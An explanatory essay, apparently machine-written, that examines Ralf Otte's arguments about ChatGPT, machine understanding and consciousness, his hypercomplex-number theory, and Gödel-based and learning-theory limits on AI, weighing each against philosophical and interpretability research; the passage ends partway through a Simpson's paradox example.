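# Ralf Otte on ChatGPT and the limits of large language models

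## Who Ralf Otte is and what he has said about language models

Ralf Otte is a German engineer who teaches industrial automation and artificial intelligence at the Technische Hochschule Ulm, a university of applied sciences in southern Germany. He also writes textbooks and popular books on AI. He uses the term "software AI" for AI that runs as a program on a digital computer. He thinks it simulates thinking and learning without understanding anything or being conscious, and that some of its limits are permanent.

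ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, is software AI in this sense, so Otte's claims about software AI as a whole also cover ChatGPT. He has said much less about ChatGPT by name. The distinction matters because he formed most of his views some years earlier, on other kinds of AI.

### Career and books

Otte wrote his doctorate on neural networks, programs built from many simple, connected computing units loosely modelled on brain cells. The author's note at the bookseller AbeBooks dates it to 1998. From 1992 to 2004 he ran the data mining centre of an international corporation, searching company and production data for useful patterns. He then headed a Swiss data mining firm until 2015, when he became a professor in Ulm. According to the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute, he now develops AI for quantum computers.

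Otte's factory years influenced his teaching. The examples in his *Künstliche Intelligenz für Dummies* (2026) include the speed of a gearbox, the viscosity of a product and monthly toothpaste sales. In these examples, machine learning is curve fitting, which means finding a formula that matches measurements from a plant and using it to predict the next value.

In a September 2020 podcast of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Otte explained how he became interested in consciousness. Wendland, Lahn and Vetter (2021) published the transcript in *In der heutigen KI ist kein Geist*. Around 2006 or 2007, the owner of the Bühler group, the Swiss company where Otte then worked, asked him whether thought alone could influence material processes. A laboratory in Princeton had studied whether people could sway random number generators by willpower. Otte's team rebuilt the experiment with several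 hundred participants and offered money to anyone who could make the generator produce more ones or more zeros, depending on the day's task. A few people seemed to manage it, but Otte said the overall result was not statistically significant. He nevertheless remained interested in how mind acts on matter.

He had published his answer in *Vorschlag einer Systemtheorie des Geistes* ("Proposal for a system theory of the mind"), which appeared in 2011 and again in 2016. In it he treats the mind as something real whose energy no instrument can measure. The list of his writings in his 2021 book *Allgemeinbildung Künstliche Intelligenz Risiko und Chance für Dummies* also includes a German patent application, filed with co-applicants in 2020, for a method of producing and using machine consciousness. The book *Maschinenbewusstsein* ("Machine consciousness") followed in 2021. So Otte is open to the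 idea of conscious machines and would like to build one, but he thinks the digital computer is the wrong hardware for it.

Most readers will know Otte from the Dummies series. His *Künstliche Intelligenz für Dummies* first came out in May 2019, with a second edition on 19 April 2023 and a third in February 2026. The 2021 book is a shorter companion, which he wrote after his wife told him that the first was too hard for lay readers. In it, he complains that journalists and philosophers are not critical enough of AI because they believe the enthusiasts, and he promises an insider's account of which parts are "hot air" and which are excellent engineering. He adds that other insiders disagree and that readers should look at two or three books before making up their minds.

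### How a language model produces an answer

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text. They split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The network uses the vectors of the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A training program then compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows. If the network gave that token the probability *p*, its error is −log *p*, which is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The program changes the network's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, to reduce the error slightly, and then moves on to the next stretch of text.

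Nearly all such models use the transformer, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google published in 2017. Its main mechanism, attention, calculates how relevant every other token in view is to a given token and mixes their vectors in those proportions. As a result, "bank" gets a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan".

A network with only this training continues text and does little else. Developers therefore train it further on example answers, on ratings of its own answers and on tasks whose results a program can check. When a user types a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software draws one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, and adds it to the text. This process repeats until the model produces an end marker. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers, as Otte illustrates with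 ChatGPT itself. Newer models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and they can use search engines or run code, but they still generate text in this way.

Every step in a language model's computation is arithmetic. Otte considers this the decisive fact about the technology, and he built his classification of AI around it.

### Levels of intelligence, weak AI and strong AI

In *Einführung in die Thematik*, the opening chapter of the 2026 edition, Otte calls a system intelligent if it has an inner model of its surroundings, reacts suitably to them, and after a mistake changes the model by thinking or learning so that its next reaction is suitable. An ordinary program can also react sensibly, but only because a programmer wrote the right branches into it. Otte does not count such programs as AI because he considers the core skill to be a system's ability to change its own "inner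 program".

Otte bases his first two levels of intelligence on the two ways to alter it. In *Kann KI ein Bewusstsein haben?*, a lecture he gave in Jena on 13 December 2023, Otte (2023) called the first level logical intelligence, which works by deduction, from given statements to new ones. His example in the 2026 book is early radio. Hertz, Tesla and Marconi needed some assumptions about nature and a long chain of inferences before anyone could conceive of a transmitter that reaches Europe from America. The second level, learning intelligence, works in the opposite direction, drawing general rules from data. He places creativity on the third level, which he calls rational or cognitive, and in the 2026 chapter he describes cognitive intelligence as the union of the other two.

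His books extend the scale upwards. In 2021 he counted five levels, and the third edition's table of contents lists eight. The levels above the third are conscious intelligence, self-conscious intelligence, two levels for feelings and will, and finally the self-referential intelligence of human beings. Today's AI stops at level three. The step to level four differs from the earlier ones because it requires experience rather than better performance.

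Otte calls existing AI "weak AI". It uses mathematics to simulate thinking, learning and some creativity, and in the Jena lecture he said that it does so excellently. He also said there that people might believe these machines really think and learn, but that they would be wrong, since all of it is simulation. In the 2026 book he allows that AI systems can think if thinking means handling symbols by mechanical rules, but adds that human thinking is something else. The two statements are compatible, but a reader who sees only one will get a one-sided view of his position.

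Otte uses "strong AI" to mean AI with consciousness, feelings and a will of its own. He said in Jena that none existed in 2023. In the 2026 chapter, he expects decades or even centuries to pass before a machine has a consciousness and will like ours.

This differs from artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which means AI that performs about as well as people across most intellectual tasks. AGI is defined by ability, regardless of whether the system feels anything. A program that could draft contracts, find faults in software, diagnose illnesses and do most other intellectual work as well as good professionals do would be AGI. If it felt nothing and wanted nothing, it would still be weak AI under Otte's definition.

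Conversely, a machine could have one ingredient of strong AI, consciousness, without being AGI, and Otte hopes for such a machine. In Jena he said that special hardware, such as neuromorphic computers (whose circuits form a network of artificial neurons), might one day have a rudimentary consciousness that never gets beyond perception.

On the summary card at the front of the 2026 book, Otte also describes strong AI as AI that is supposed to match human intelligence, and a few lines later he calls it science fiction. The definition he relies on elsewhere supports only a claim about consciousness, will and emotion, but this wording could be read as a forecast of what machines will be able to do. He gives other reasons for denying that AI can match people in ability. In Jena, he said that infinitely many problems cannot be put into mathematical form and so are closed to AI in principle, and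 that many more are closed in practice for lack of training data.

### The dated record

In the 2020 podcast, Otte said that today's AI contains no mind at all, and he called the methods of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) "highly trivial", however complicated their mathematics. He was talking about robots, self-driving cars and neural networks in general. The 2021 book has a section on chatbots, another on whether a machine that handles symbols can grasp their meaning, and a chapter on "insurmountable hurdles" with headings about truth, machine learning and consciousness. His case against software AI was largely complete before ChatGPT came out, and he later extended it to language models.

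The second edition of the Dummies book went on sale less than five months after ChatGPT's release. None of its eighteen chapters is about language models, but little follows from that, because a 512-page textbook takes months to produce. The short sections Otte added are about quantum computers, a possible test for consciousness and ten reasons why fully autonomous driving will never work.

By the Jena lecture of December 2023 he had had a year to watch ChatGPT in use. The Collegium Europaeum Jenense had invited him to speak on whether AI can be conscious, and on one slide he gave six limits that he regards as insurmountable for software AI:

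1. AI does not understand what it does.
2. AI cannot infer all the truths of the world, for which he cites the incompleteness theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931.
3. AI cannot learn universally valid knowledge.
4. AI has no consciousness and therefore cannot perceive anything.
5. AI has no feelings.
6. AI has no will.

He listed two practical hurdles below them. The first is that learning methods based on neural networks need enormous amounts of data to set their weights. ChatGPT appears on the lecture's slides only here, in brackets, as an example of the "big data" approach. The second is that machine learning systems very often give wrong answers for cases outside the range of their training data. In his closing summary, he changed "very often" to "mostly".

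He attributes this second hurdle to systems on level two, the learning level, but in the same lecture he places current software AI as a whole on level three. The slides therefore don't make clear whether he meant the hurdle to apply to ChatGPT.

Another slide applies to chatbots without naming them. Otte wrote that AI is "dumber" than people in nearly all everyday matters, and his examples range from driving and clearing tables to small talk and conversation about films. The last two are odd choices for December 2023, when millions of people were chatting with ChatGPT about whatever they liked. He may have meant that such talk is hollow if nobody on the other side has seen the film, but as a claim about performance it was doubtful even then. In the 2026 book, he counts chatbots that speak with us in natural language among the achievements of weak AI.

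The third edition of *Künstliche Intelligenz für Dummies* has a new chapter of about seventy pages (297–366) on generative AI and "language machines", Otte's term for language models. He explains in the preliminary notes that he added it because generative AI has become outstandingly important for society and because, for many people, the age of AI only began with these systems.

The chapter covers word vectors, older kinds of network, the transformer and then ChatGPT, with a table of the models that interested him in the summer of 2025. Some of its headings are close to admiring. He writes of the "magic" of the transformer, and under the question of how clever language machines are he puts "cognition, level 3", the highest level he gives any software. The next two headings are about limits. The first is about mishaps and early limits, which better engineering might fix. The second is "the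 ultimate limits of all language machines", where "all" extends his claim to future models as well as ChatGPT.

At the front of the same book, he states the general claim more technically. He calls language models "universal language systems" but writes that AI that runs on algorithms can never by itself overcome certain problems with the complexity of second-order predicate logic, in which statements can be about properties as well as things. He concludes that such AI is unsuitable in principle for fully autonomous driving and for automated court judgments. Driving has been his usual example for years. The example of court judgments extends his general thesis about software to a language task that people might actually give a language model.

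## Understanding and consciousness: why Otte says software has neither

The first limit on Otte's Jena slide is that AI does not understand what it does. Otte called this the "paradox of syntax and semantics" and gave it one line. Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics is what they mean. With the help of his other texts, the argument can be laid out like this:

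1. A computer running a program only rearranges symbols according to their form.
2. Rules about form do not settle what the symbols mean.
3. To understand something is to grasp what it means.
4. So a computer does not understand anything merely by running a program.

The first premise is close to what Otte said in the 2020 podcast that Wendland and colleagues transcribed. He cited the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's hypothesis that moving physical symbols around is enough for intelligence, and called this the basis of all AI. Otte (2021) applied the point to chatbots in *Maschinenbewusstsein*. Siri, he wrote, matches the sounds we make to a pattern and jumps to the matching subroutine, so it does what we want without understanding a word.

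ChatGPT doesn't work like that, since nobody wrote subroutines for its answers. The first premise still holds, because the chips multiply and add numbers in the same way whatever the numbers stand for. The second premise is plausible too. A column of figures could be temperatures in Ulm or share prices, and you can't work out which from the rule for averaging them.

But the conclusion is weaker than the claim on Otte's slide. It leaves open whether a machine could understand because of something besides its program, such as a camera, or training text by people who had seen what they described. Otte has to rule these out as well to get from "not merely by running a program" to "AI does not understand".

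### The Chinese Room

The American philosopher John Searle made the best-known version of the argument in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), where he argued that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man compares the characters' shapes as the rules direct and passes characters back out, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he understands none of the conversation.

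According to the "systems reply", the man is only one component, like a processor, and the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. Then he would be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know what the characters meant. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain two systems, and that the English-speaking one would have no access to what the other understands.

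Intuition is hard to trust here. A language model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion arithmetic steps for each token. At one step per second, the man would need more than 6,000 years to produce one token, and nobody has a reliable sense of what a process of that size could or couldn't understand.

In the "robot reply", the computer has a body with cameras and arms, so the word "salt" is connected to actual salt. Searle thought this only gave the man more symbols, since he wouldn't know that some of them came from a camera. Experts are still divided. In the University of Passau's *Machines with a pinch of common sense?*, one linguist thinks a robot with a language model understands a request for the salt, and his colleague disagrees. Otte agrees with Searle. In the 2020 podcast he said that no robot can look at its surroundings, because the camera's data only end up as numbers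 in its memory.

Searle and Otte also both distinguish a simulation from the real thing. Searle pointed out that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. In 2021 Otte gave the example of a partner who says "I love you". We want it to be true, he argued, and anyone satisfied with the simulation can marry a robot. In *With Heart and Soul?*, an article for the Goethe-Institut, he applies the distinction to generative AI, writing that such systems simulate seeing, hearing, writing and speaking excellently but that everything is "still just a simulation".

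Simulating a storm or love doesn't produce the real thing, but simulating some other things does. A calculator that simulates adding 17 and 25 has added them, and a chess program that simulates beating someone has beaten them. Whether understanding is more like a storm or addition depends on what we mean by "understanding".

### Explaining a joke

In the 2021 book, Otte says people need a mind for activities such as telling jokes, arguing, writing poetry and loving. Suppose a man asks a librarian for a book about paranoia, and she whispers, "It's right behind you." A current language model can explain that her words tell him where the book is and are also what a paranoid person fears hearing.

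The joke is old, so the model's explanation may come from its training text. A better test is to change the joke. If the man asks for a book about gardening, the model should explain why the punchline no longer works. Another test is to ask for a similar joke about a different anxiety, which the model couldn't produce just by recalling one stored explanation. Current models usually pass both tests.

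Understanding as an ability means drawing the right inferences, noticing which changes matter and using an idea in new cases. Understanding as an experience is what happens when you get a joke and find it funny. A language model's good explanation of a joke is strong evidence of the ability but very weak evidence of the experience, since its training text is full of people describing what amused them.

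Otte mostly uses "understanding" to mean the experience of understanding. On his 2021 scale, level four is "conscious perception and conscious understanding", which no machine has reached. If understanding has to be conscious, then "AI does not understand" follows from "AI is not conscious", and the argument about symbols adds little.

However, the same book also makes predictions about ability, including that software AI would never be able to talk with someone about a film they had seen together. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) complains about this kind of shift. He describes "countless people" who insist that a program could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, without being conscious, but who then defend this with arguments that assume no program could pass. A chatbot that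 talks well about films would disprove Otte's prediction but not his claim about experience.

### What researchers find inside language models

Interpretability research studies the computations inside neural networks, so its evidence about a model's abilities doesn't depend on the model's answers alone. In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (March 2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable stand-in for parts of the network, made of units called features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They traced which features influenced which others, then checked the results by changing the activity of the original model.

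One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activated features for Texas, which the prompt had not mentioned, and answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these features with ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". They also found that the model chose possible rhymes before it began a line of verse. In a sample of 25 poems, they inserted a different rhyme word at that point, and the model ended the line with it in 70 percent of cases.

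So a language model's answer at least sometimes depends on an internal state that works like the idea of Texas, and it would be wrong to say that the model only ever matches surface patterns of words. However, the method gave the team a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Searle could also object that "Texas" is the researchers' label, and that inside the machine the feature is just another number.

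Lindsey's "Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models" (October 2025) bears more directly on consciousness. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, inserted it into a model during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and correctly named the concept in about 20 percent of trials. The model therefore has some access to its own states, but it is unreliable. Lindsey didn't take this ability as proof of experience.

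### Perception, feeling and will

Otte's fourth limit is that AI cannot perceive anything, because perception presupposes consciousness. In the 2021 book, he defines perceiving as taking in information and evaluating it subjectively. He considers using "perception" for the changing currents in a computer when camera data arrive, but rejects this because people don't normally use the word that way. He also concedes that nobody can show how a computer takes in a signal subjectively, and that it is disputed whether computers can already perceive. The 2023 slide makes a stronger claim than the book, stating flatly that AI "cannot" perceive.

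Feeling and will, Otte's fifth and sixth limits, require more than consciousness. In *On a heuristic approach to the description of consciousness*, Otte (2024) argues that human consciousness needs chemical, biological and social processes as well as a physical basis, and that a machine can have only the physical basis. A summary of his Luxembourg keynote, *Beyond algorithm based AI concepts*, also says that human consciousness relies on bodily experience. The conscious machine he hopes for would see a green wall but never like green or want to repaint the wall.

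### Waves without real energy

Otte's theory of consciousness also starts from the colour green. When you look at a green wall, he argues, no part of your brain tissue turns green, and instruments find only electrical, magnetic and chemical signals. In Jena he considered three explanations. The green might be imaginary, but then the imagined image must still be stored somewhere. It might be identical to the brain signals, but those have no colour, which leads back to the first explanation. He therefore prefers the third, that conscious processes are real but have no energy an instrument can detect.

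The weak step in Otte's argument is the assumption that experiencing green requires storing something green. The philosopher U. T. Place criticised this kind of reasoning in 1956. A photo file of a green wall contains only numbers, and the word "green" can be printed in black. Otte could reply that the file isn't green for anyone until somebody looks at the picture. He would be right that science has no agreed explanation of why seeing feels like anything, but the lack of one isn't evidence for a new kind of energy.

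His proposal builds on quantum mechanics. Physicists describe a particle by a wave whose values are complex numbers, of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i*·*i* = −1. A mathematical operation on the wave gives its energy, which is a real number. Otte wanted waves whose energy is not a real number. In 2014 he, Torsten Hertig and Philip Höhmann published an algebra with three units besides 1, called *i*, *j* and *k*. The algebra had to allow non-real energies, waves, a Fourier transform (which splits signals into simple waves) and a Schrödinger equation (the basic law of quantum waves). Otte writes that probably only one of the 8^16 possible sets of multiplication rules (about 281 trillion) meets these demands.

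The algebra has two parts. The numbers built from 1 and *i* are the ordinary complex numbers, which describe matter. The numbers built from *j* and *k* follow these rules:

*j*·*j* = −*k*, *k*·*j* = *j*, *k*·*k* = *k*

A simple wave in the second part is *k*·*e*^(*jy*), or *k* cos *y* + *j* sin *y*. Its energy is a multiple of *k*, which Otte suggests could mean that no instrument can measure it. Because waves can carry information, he calls such states "hypercomplex data spaces". In his view, human consciousness uses them to encode qualia, the felt qualities of experience.

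The multiplication rules give a reason to doubt this interpretation. Within the second part, *k* behaves like the number 1 and *j* behaves like *i*, so multiplying one of these waves by 5*k* has the same effect as multiplying it by 5. A physicist could therefore just as well call an energy of 5*k* an energy of 5, and nothing in the algebra makes it unmeasurable.

Otte also needs consciousness to affect matter, since otherwise a decision could never raise an arm. He points to this equation:

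*e*^(*ix*) · *k*·*e*^(*jy*) = *k*·*e*^(*j*(*x*+*y*))

Otte takes it as a sign that the two parts can influence each other, perhaps because hypercomplex states shift the probabilities of quantum events in the brain. But the right-hand side of the equation lies entirely in the *j*–*k* part, so the equation shows how a matter wave could change a mind wave, while his argument needs a mind wave to change a matter wave. He says that his view is too unusual to accept without proof, and that these interactions may be mathematical oddities with no relevance to nature.

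In the foreword to his 2016 monograph, *Vorschlag einer Systemtheorie des Geistes*, Otte defends his approach by saying that mathematical solutions very often have counterparts in nature. But solutions often lack such counterparts, as with the equation for how long a dropped stone takes to land, which also has a negative solution that physicists discard.

Physicists have looked into hypercomplex numbers for other reasons, and Asher Peres proposed an experiment in the 1970s. According to the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg article *Quantum mechanics hypercomplex or just complex* (2025), there is still no conclusive evidence that quantum physics needs these numbers, though nobody has ruled it out. Even if quantum physics did need them, that would not connect them to consciousness.

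### Why complex software is not enough

Otte thinks hypercomplex states arise wherever there are quantum phenomena, which means everywhere. In the podcast he agreed with panpsychism, the view that all matter has mental properties, to the extent that mind pervades every piece of matter. His view implies that a laptop contains such states too, but he claims it can't use them.

Otte argues that any mental processes in a digital chip are confined to individual transistors. The circuit registers only a zero or a one, so quantum effects in the material never enter the computation. A bigger neural network doesn't change this, because its complexity lies in the mathematics and the hardware remains just as simple. He rejects digital neuromorphic chips for the same reason and wants analogue ones with memristors, components whose electrical resistance depends on the current that has already passed through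 them. The resistance would serve as the weight between two artificial neurons, and quantum effects would help to set it. He also considers quantum computers suitable.

Otte believes such a machine could really look at things. We see a tree out in the garden, not inside our heads, and he explains this by saying that the hypercomplex waves in the brain have no location and are "coincident" with the object outside. This explanation has trouble with stars that burned out long ago, which we can still see even though there is no object left for the waves to coincide with.

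In the May 2024 paper, Otte made an exception for ChatGPT. Five months earlier, he had told an audience in Jena that digital AI computers produce no usable consciousness phenomena. He now wrote that ChatGPT and similar systems might already be using hypercomplex states, "if only marginally". His reason was that they need less training data than the theory of language would suggest. He argued that a network normally needs far more training examples than it has weights, but that ChatGPT works without that many.

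There are more ordinary explanations. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT's first model, on about 300 billion tokens for 175 billion weights, which is fewer than two tokens per weight. But researchers had already found that networks with more weights than examples can generalise well. Developers have also started using much more data. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model of April 2024 on roughly 1,900 tokens per weight. Otte's own mechanism also has hardly any way to influence the text. The only deliberate element of chance in generating text is the draw of the next token, and software usually makes that draw with pseudo-random numbers, which are also produced by arithmetic.

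### The experiments

If mental states shift the odds of quantum events, random number generators are an obvious place to look for the effect. Otte found no significant effect in his experiment with such generators. The Princeton laboratory that inspired it tried to repeat its own findings with groups in Freiburg and Giessen, but their joint report of 2000 showed no significant shift of the kind the original experiments had suggested.

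He presented two further experiments in Jena. One would test whether neural networks on quantum computers can learn from very few examples, by comparing them with ordinary networks. The other would run calculations on two quantum computers about 6,000 kilometres apart, with no physical contact or entanglement (the quantum link that correlates distant particles). Standard physics predicts that their results will be independent. Otte thought hypercomplex data spaces probably aren't tied to a place, so the results might correlate. This test had not yet been run in December 2023, and five months later he wrote that proof and experimental data were missing.

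He has continued to work on the subject, publishing the journal article *On Possible Advantages of Conscious Systems and a Turing Test for Consciousness* (2024) and the book chapter *Beyond algorithm-based AI concepts* (2025). In 2020 he expected neuromorphic computers with the first "artefacts" of consciousness within two or three years, but at the end of 2023 he said only that it should be possible to develop them.

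Otte accepts that he can't measure consciousness directly and wants to detect it by its effects, as physicists detected the electric field by the force on a test charge. The effect he has in mind is better performance, and in the podcast he hoped that a neuromorphic computer would recognise traffic lights and pedestrians with a tenth of the usual neurons or fewer. That would be great engineering, but it wouldn't show that the computer was conscious, because analogue hardware could be more efficient for ordinary electrical reasons. The test could easily mislead, as when Otte took ChatGPT's modest need for data as a hint of consciousness, although known properties of neural networks could explain it.

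### Functionalism and integrated information theory

Functionalists reject Otte's starting point. They hold that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects. Pain, for example, is the state that injury typically causes and that makes a creature cry out and avoid whatever hurt it. On this view, a program that had states with the right causes and effects would have a mind, whatever hardware it ran on.

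Blum and Blum (2021), in *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective*, work this out as a formal design, the Conscious Turing Machine. Many specialised processors compete to place a small chunk of information in a short-term memory that holds only one chunk at a time. The machine then broadcasts the winning chunk to all the processors, and the Blums define conscious awareness as this broadcast. An ordinary computer could run such a design. Otte disputes that it would feel anything, and defining consciousness as a broadcast doesn't settle the question.

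The philosopher David Chalmers argues for functionalism with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. Your behaviour never changes, so it would be strange if your experience faded without your being able to notice or mention it. Otte can reject this argument because, on his theory, digital chips couldn't do the same job. They would cut the brain off from its hypercomplex states, and your performance would suffer. This makes the disagreement partly empirical, but so far he has no evidence that brains work this way.

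Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, is much closer to Otte's view. It ties consciousness to a quantity called Φ (phi), which measures how much the parts of a physical system influence one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Because Φ depends on the hardware's causal structure, the theory implies that a conventional digital computer has next to no consciousness, even if it perfectly simulates a human brain. Neuromorphic hardware with the right feedback connections could have more.

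When Wendland raised Tononi's theory in the podcast, Otte called it completely wrong. Wendland had described it as the idea that a driverless car becomes conscious once it integrates enough information, which makes it sound like a claim about data processing. Otte then said that the mental processes in separate transistors must be integrated into a higher structure before consciousness can arise. Tononi's followers could accept much of that, but they would disagree with him about the new form of energy, which their theory doesn't require.

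Integrated information theory has many critics. Aaronson showed in 2014 that the theory implies a large enough grid of very simple logic gates would be more conscious than a person. But its supporters worked with supporters of a rival theory to help design an experiment that tested both. The Cogitate Consortium published the results in *Nature* in 2025, and the brain recordings from 256 people contradicted important predictions of both theories.

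## Limits of logic and learning: Gödel, extrapolation and the need for data

The second and third limits on Otte's Jena slide are that AI cannot infer all the truths of the world and cannot learn universally valid knowledge. These limits concern what AI can do rather than what it experiences, so they don't depend on his theory of consciousness. The same is true of his two practical hurdles, which are that AI needs huge amounts of data and gives wrong answers outside the range of its training data.

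### Gödel's theorem

Otte bases the second limit on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which is about formal systems. A formal system has axioms (statements it starts from) and rules for deriving other statements from them, and a program can check whether a derivation follows the rules. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In the slightly stronger form that J. Barkley Rosser proved in 1936, the theorem is:

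*If a formal system F is consistent and includes the addition and multiplication of whole numbers, there is a statement about whole numbers that F can neither prove nor disprove.*

Gödel found such a statement by turning claims about proofs into claims about numbers:

1. He gave every formula and every proof its own number. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation, so a formula in F can express the claim that some other formula has no proof in F.
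2. Some formulas have a blank for a number *n*. Let A be the formula "If you put *n* into the blank of formula number *n*, the result has no proof in F."
3. A has a number too, which we can call *a*. Put *a* into A's own blank and call the result G.
4. G now means "If you put *a* into the blank of formula number *a*, the result has no proof in F." But that result is G itself, so G means "G has no proof in F."

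If F could prove G, it could also verify this proof by calculation, and so prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G. So if F is consistent, G has no proof in F. That is what G means, so G is true.

In the podcast that Wendland and colleagues transcribed, Otte called Gödel's result one of the greatest feats of genius. He concluded that people and machines differ fundamentally. Computers can only run logic, he argued, so on a machine "everything is provable", while people can handle truths that nobody can prove. He still held this view in a 2025 opinion piece for Physik Journal, where he wrote that AI's intelligence, unlike ours, rests on mathematics. He concluded that the limits of mathematics are therefore the ultimate limits of any AI, and that AI will never surpass people at highly complex, self-referential problems.

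Everything on a machine is provable in one sense. If a program prints a sentence, you can prove that it does so by following the computation step by step. But the sentence itself may be unprovable or even false. One line of code can print "G is true" or "2 + 2 = 5".

A language model is like these programs in this respect. Its computation follows strict rules, but the rules produce probabilities for tokens, and nothing restricts the resulting text to provable statements. It can explain why G is true, but it can also make factual errors, such as getting the date of a battle wrong. Volker Tresp, a German machine learning researcher, says newer reasoning models seem able to propose hypotheses, discard them and try new approaches. This is closer to guessing and checking than to deriving theorems from axioms.

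Alan Turing made a similar point in a 1947 lecture. He accepted that results like Gödel's limit machines that never make mistakes, but he thought they implied nothing about the intelligence of a machine that is allowed to be wrong.

### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas published the best-known argument from Gödel's theorem against thinking machines. The physicist Roger Penrose, whom Otte named in the podcast as one of the thinkers he follows, developed it in two books. Suppose a machine used a formal system F to prove exactly the mathematical truths that you can recognise. You can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that F's Gödel sentence, G, is true, but F can't prove it. So you can do something the machine can't, and the same argument works against any other machine.

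But Gödel's reasoning only shows that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To know that G is true, you also need to know that F is consistent. Since F is supposed to match your own mathematical thinking, you would have to know that your thinking contains no contradictions. Hilary Putnam raised this objection in 1960, and there is historical reason to take it seriously. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years building a system for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

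A machine can also move to a stronger system by adding G to F as a new axiom, which makes G immediately provable. The enlarged system has an unprovable truth of its own, which the machine can add as well, and so on. The machine has to assume that F is consistent before adding G, but so does a person. It will never reach all the truths of arithmetic this way, but nobody has shown that people can either.

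C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can see that it is true and say so. It would be odd to conclude that Lucas was less intelligent than everyone else, and just as odd to conclude that a machine is less intelligent than us because it can't prove one particular sentence about itself.

Gödel was more careful than Lucas or Otte. In a 1951 lecture, he concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine in mathematics or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. He favoured the first possibility but didn't think his theorem settled the matter.

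Otte is therefore right that a consistent AI can't prove every truth, but he hasn't shown that people have an advantage. In the podcast, he also argued that because there is more truth than proof, algorithms must not decide who goes to prison or who gets an operation. But neither judges nor language models derive their verdicts from axioms, so Gödel's theorem isn't a good reason to want a human judge. There are other good reasons, such as having someone to hold responsible.

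### Learning from examples

The third limit is an old problem in philosophy. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no number of observed cases guarantees that the next one will be the same. Europeans had seen only white swans until Dutch sailors came across black ones in Western Australia in 1697. A program that learns from examples has the same problem, because it can learn only from the examples it has seen.

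Otte doesn't underestimate what neural networks can do with those examples. In *Maschinenbewusstsein*, Otte mentions a proof from 1989 that they can learn "everything that is learnable at all". The theorem that George Cybenko published that year is more modest. Take any continuous function *f* on a bounded region that includes its edges, and any margin of error ε greater than zero. Then there is a neural network *N* such that:

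|*f*(*x*) − *N*(*x*)| < ε for every *x* in the region

The theorem doesn't provide a way to find this network or say how many examples are needed, and it guarantees nothing outside the region. In a standard network of Cybenko's type, each unit's output stays between 0 and 1, so the whole network's output also has an upper limit. A function like *x*² has no upper limit, so the network's error grows without limit as *x* gets larger.

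A simpler case shows how this happens. Suppose a program is given the points (0,0), (1,1), (2,4) and (3,9) and can only fit straight lines. Least squares, the usual method, gives the line *y* = 3*x* − 1. It misses each point by only 1, which might look acceptable on a factory's control screen. But at *x* = 10 the line gives 29, while the square of 10 is 100.

You could let the program use curves, and it might then find *y* = *x*², which fits all four points exactly. But this formula fits them exactly too:

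*y* = *x*² + *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3)

The added part is zero at 0, 1, 2 and 3. At *x* = 10 it is 5,040, so the formula gives 5,140 instead of 100. You can't tell from the four points alone which formula is right.

People have this problem too. Most of us would answer 100 because squares are simple and familiar, which usually works but isn't guaranteed to. A language model would probably also answer 100, since its training text is full of square numbers. You can only be sure if you know something besides the four points, for example that *y* is the area of a square tile with sides of length *x*, and a program can use that information too.

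Otte's stronger claim was that level-two systems (those that only learn) mostly give wrong answers outside the range of their training data. The meaning of "range" is clear for a gearbox whose only input is speed, but much less clear for pictures or text. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), Randall Balestriero, Jerome Pesenti and Yann LeCun counted a new case as inside the range if it was a weighted average of training cases, and found that new images in standard collections almost never were. If learning systems were mostly wrong outside that range, image recognition would hardly work. Models become less reliable as cases get less like the training data, but there is no sharp border beyond which they usually fail.

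Otte has a better argument about causes. In *Allgemeinbildung Künstliche Intelligenz Risiko und Chance für Dummies*, he writes that neural networks find only statistical connections, never causal ones, and that companies often draw false conclusions because checking for causes costs too much. The book has tables of a driving school's failure rates over two days, first combined and then for each day. This is a typical setting for Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern reverses when you split up the data. Here is an example with invented numbers:

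| | Men who failed | Women who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, lenient examiner | 8 of 80 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Day 2, strict examiner | 12 of 20 (60%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Both days | 20 of 100 (20%) | 41 of 100 (41%) |

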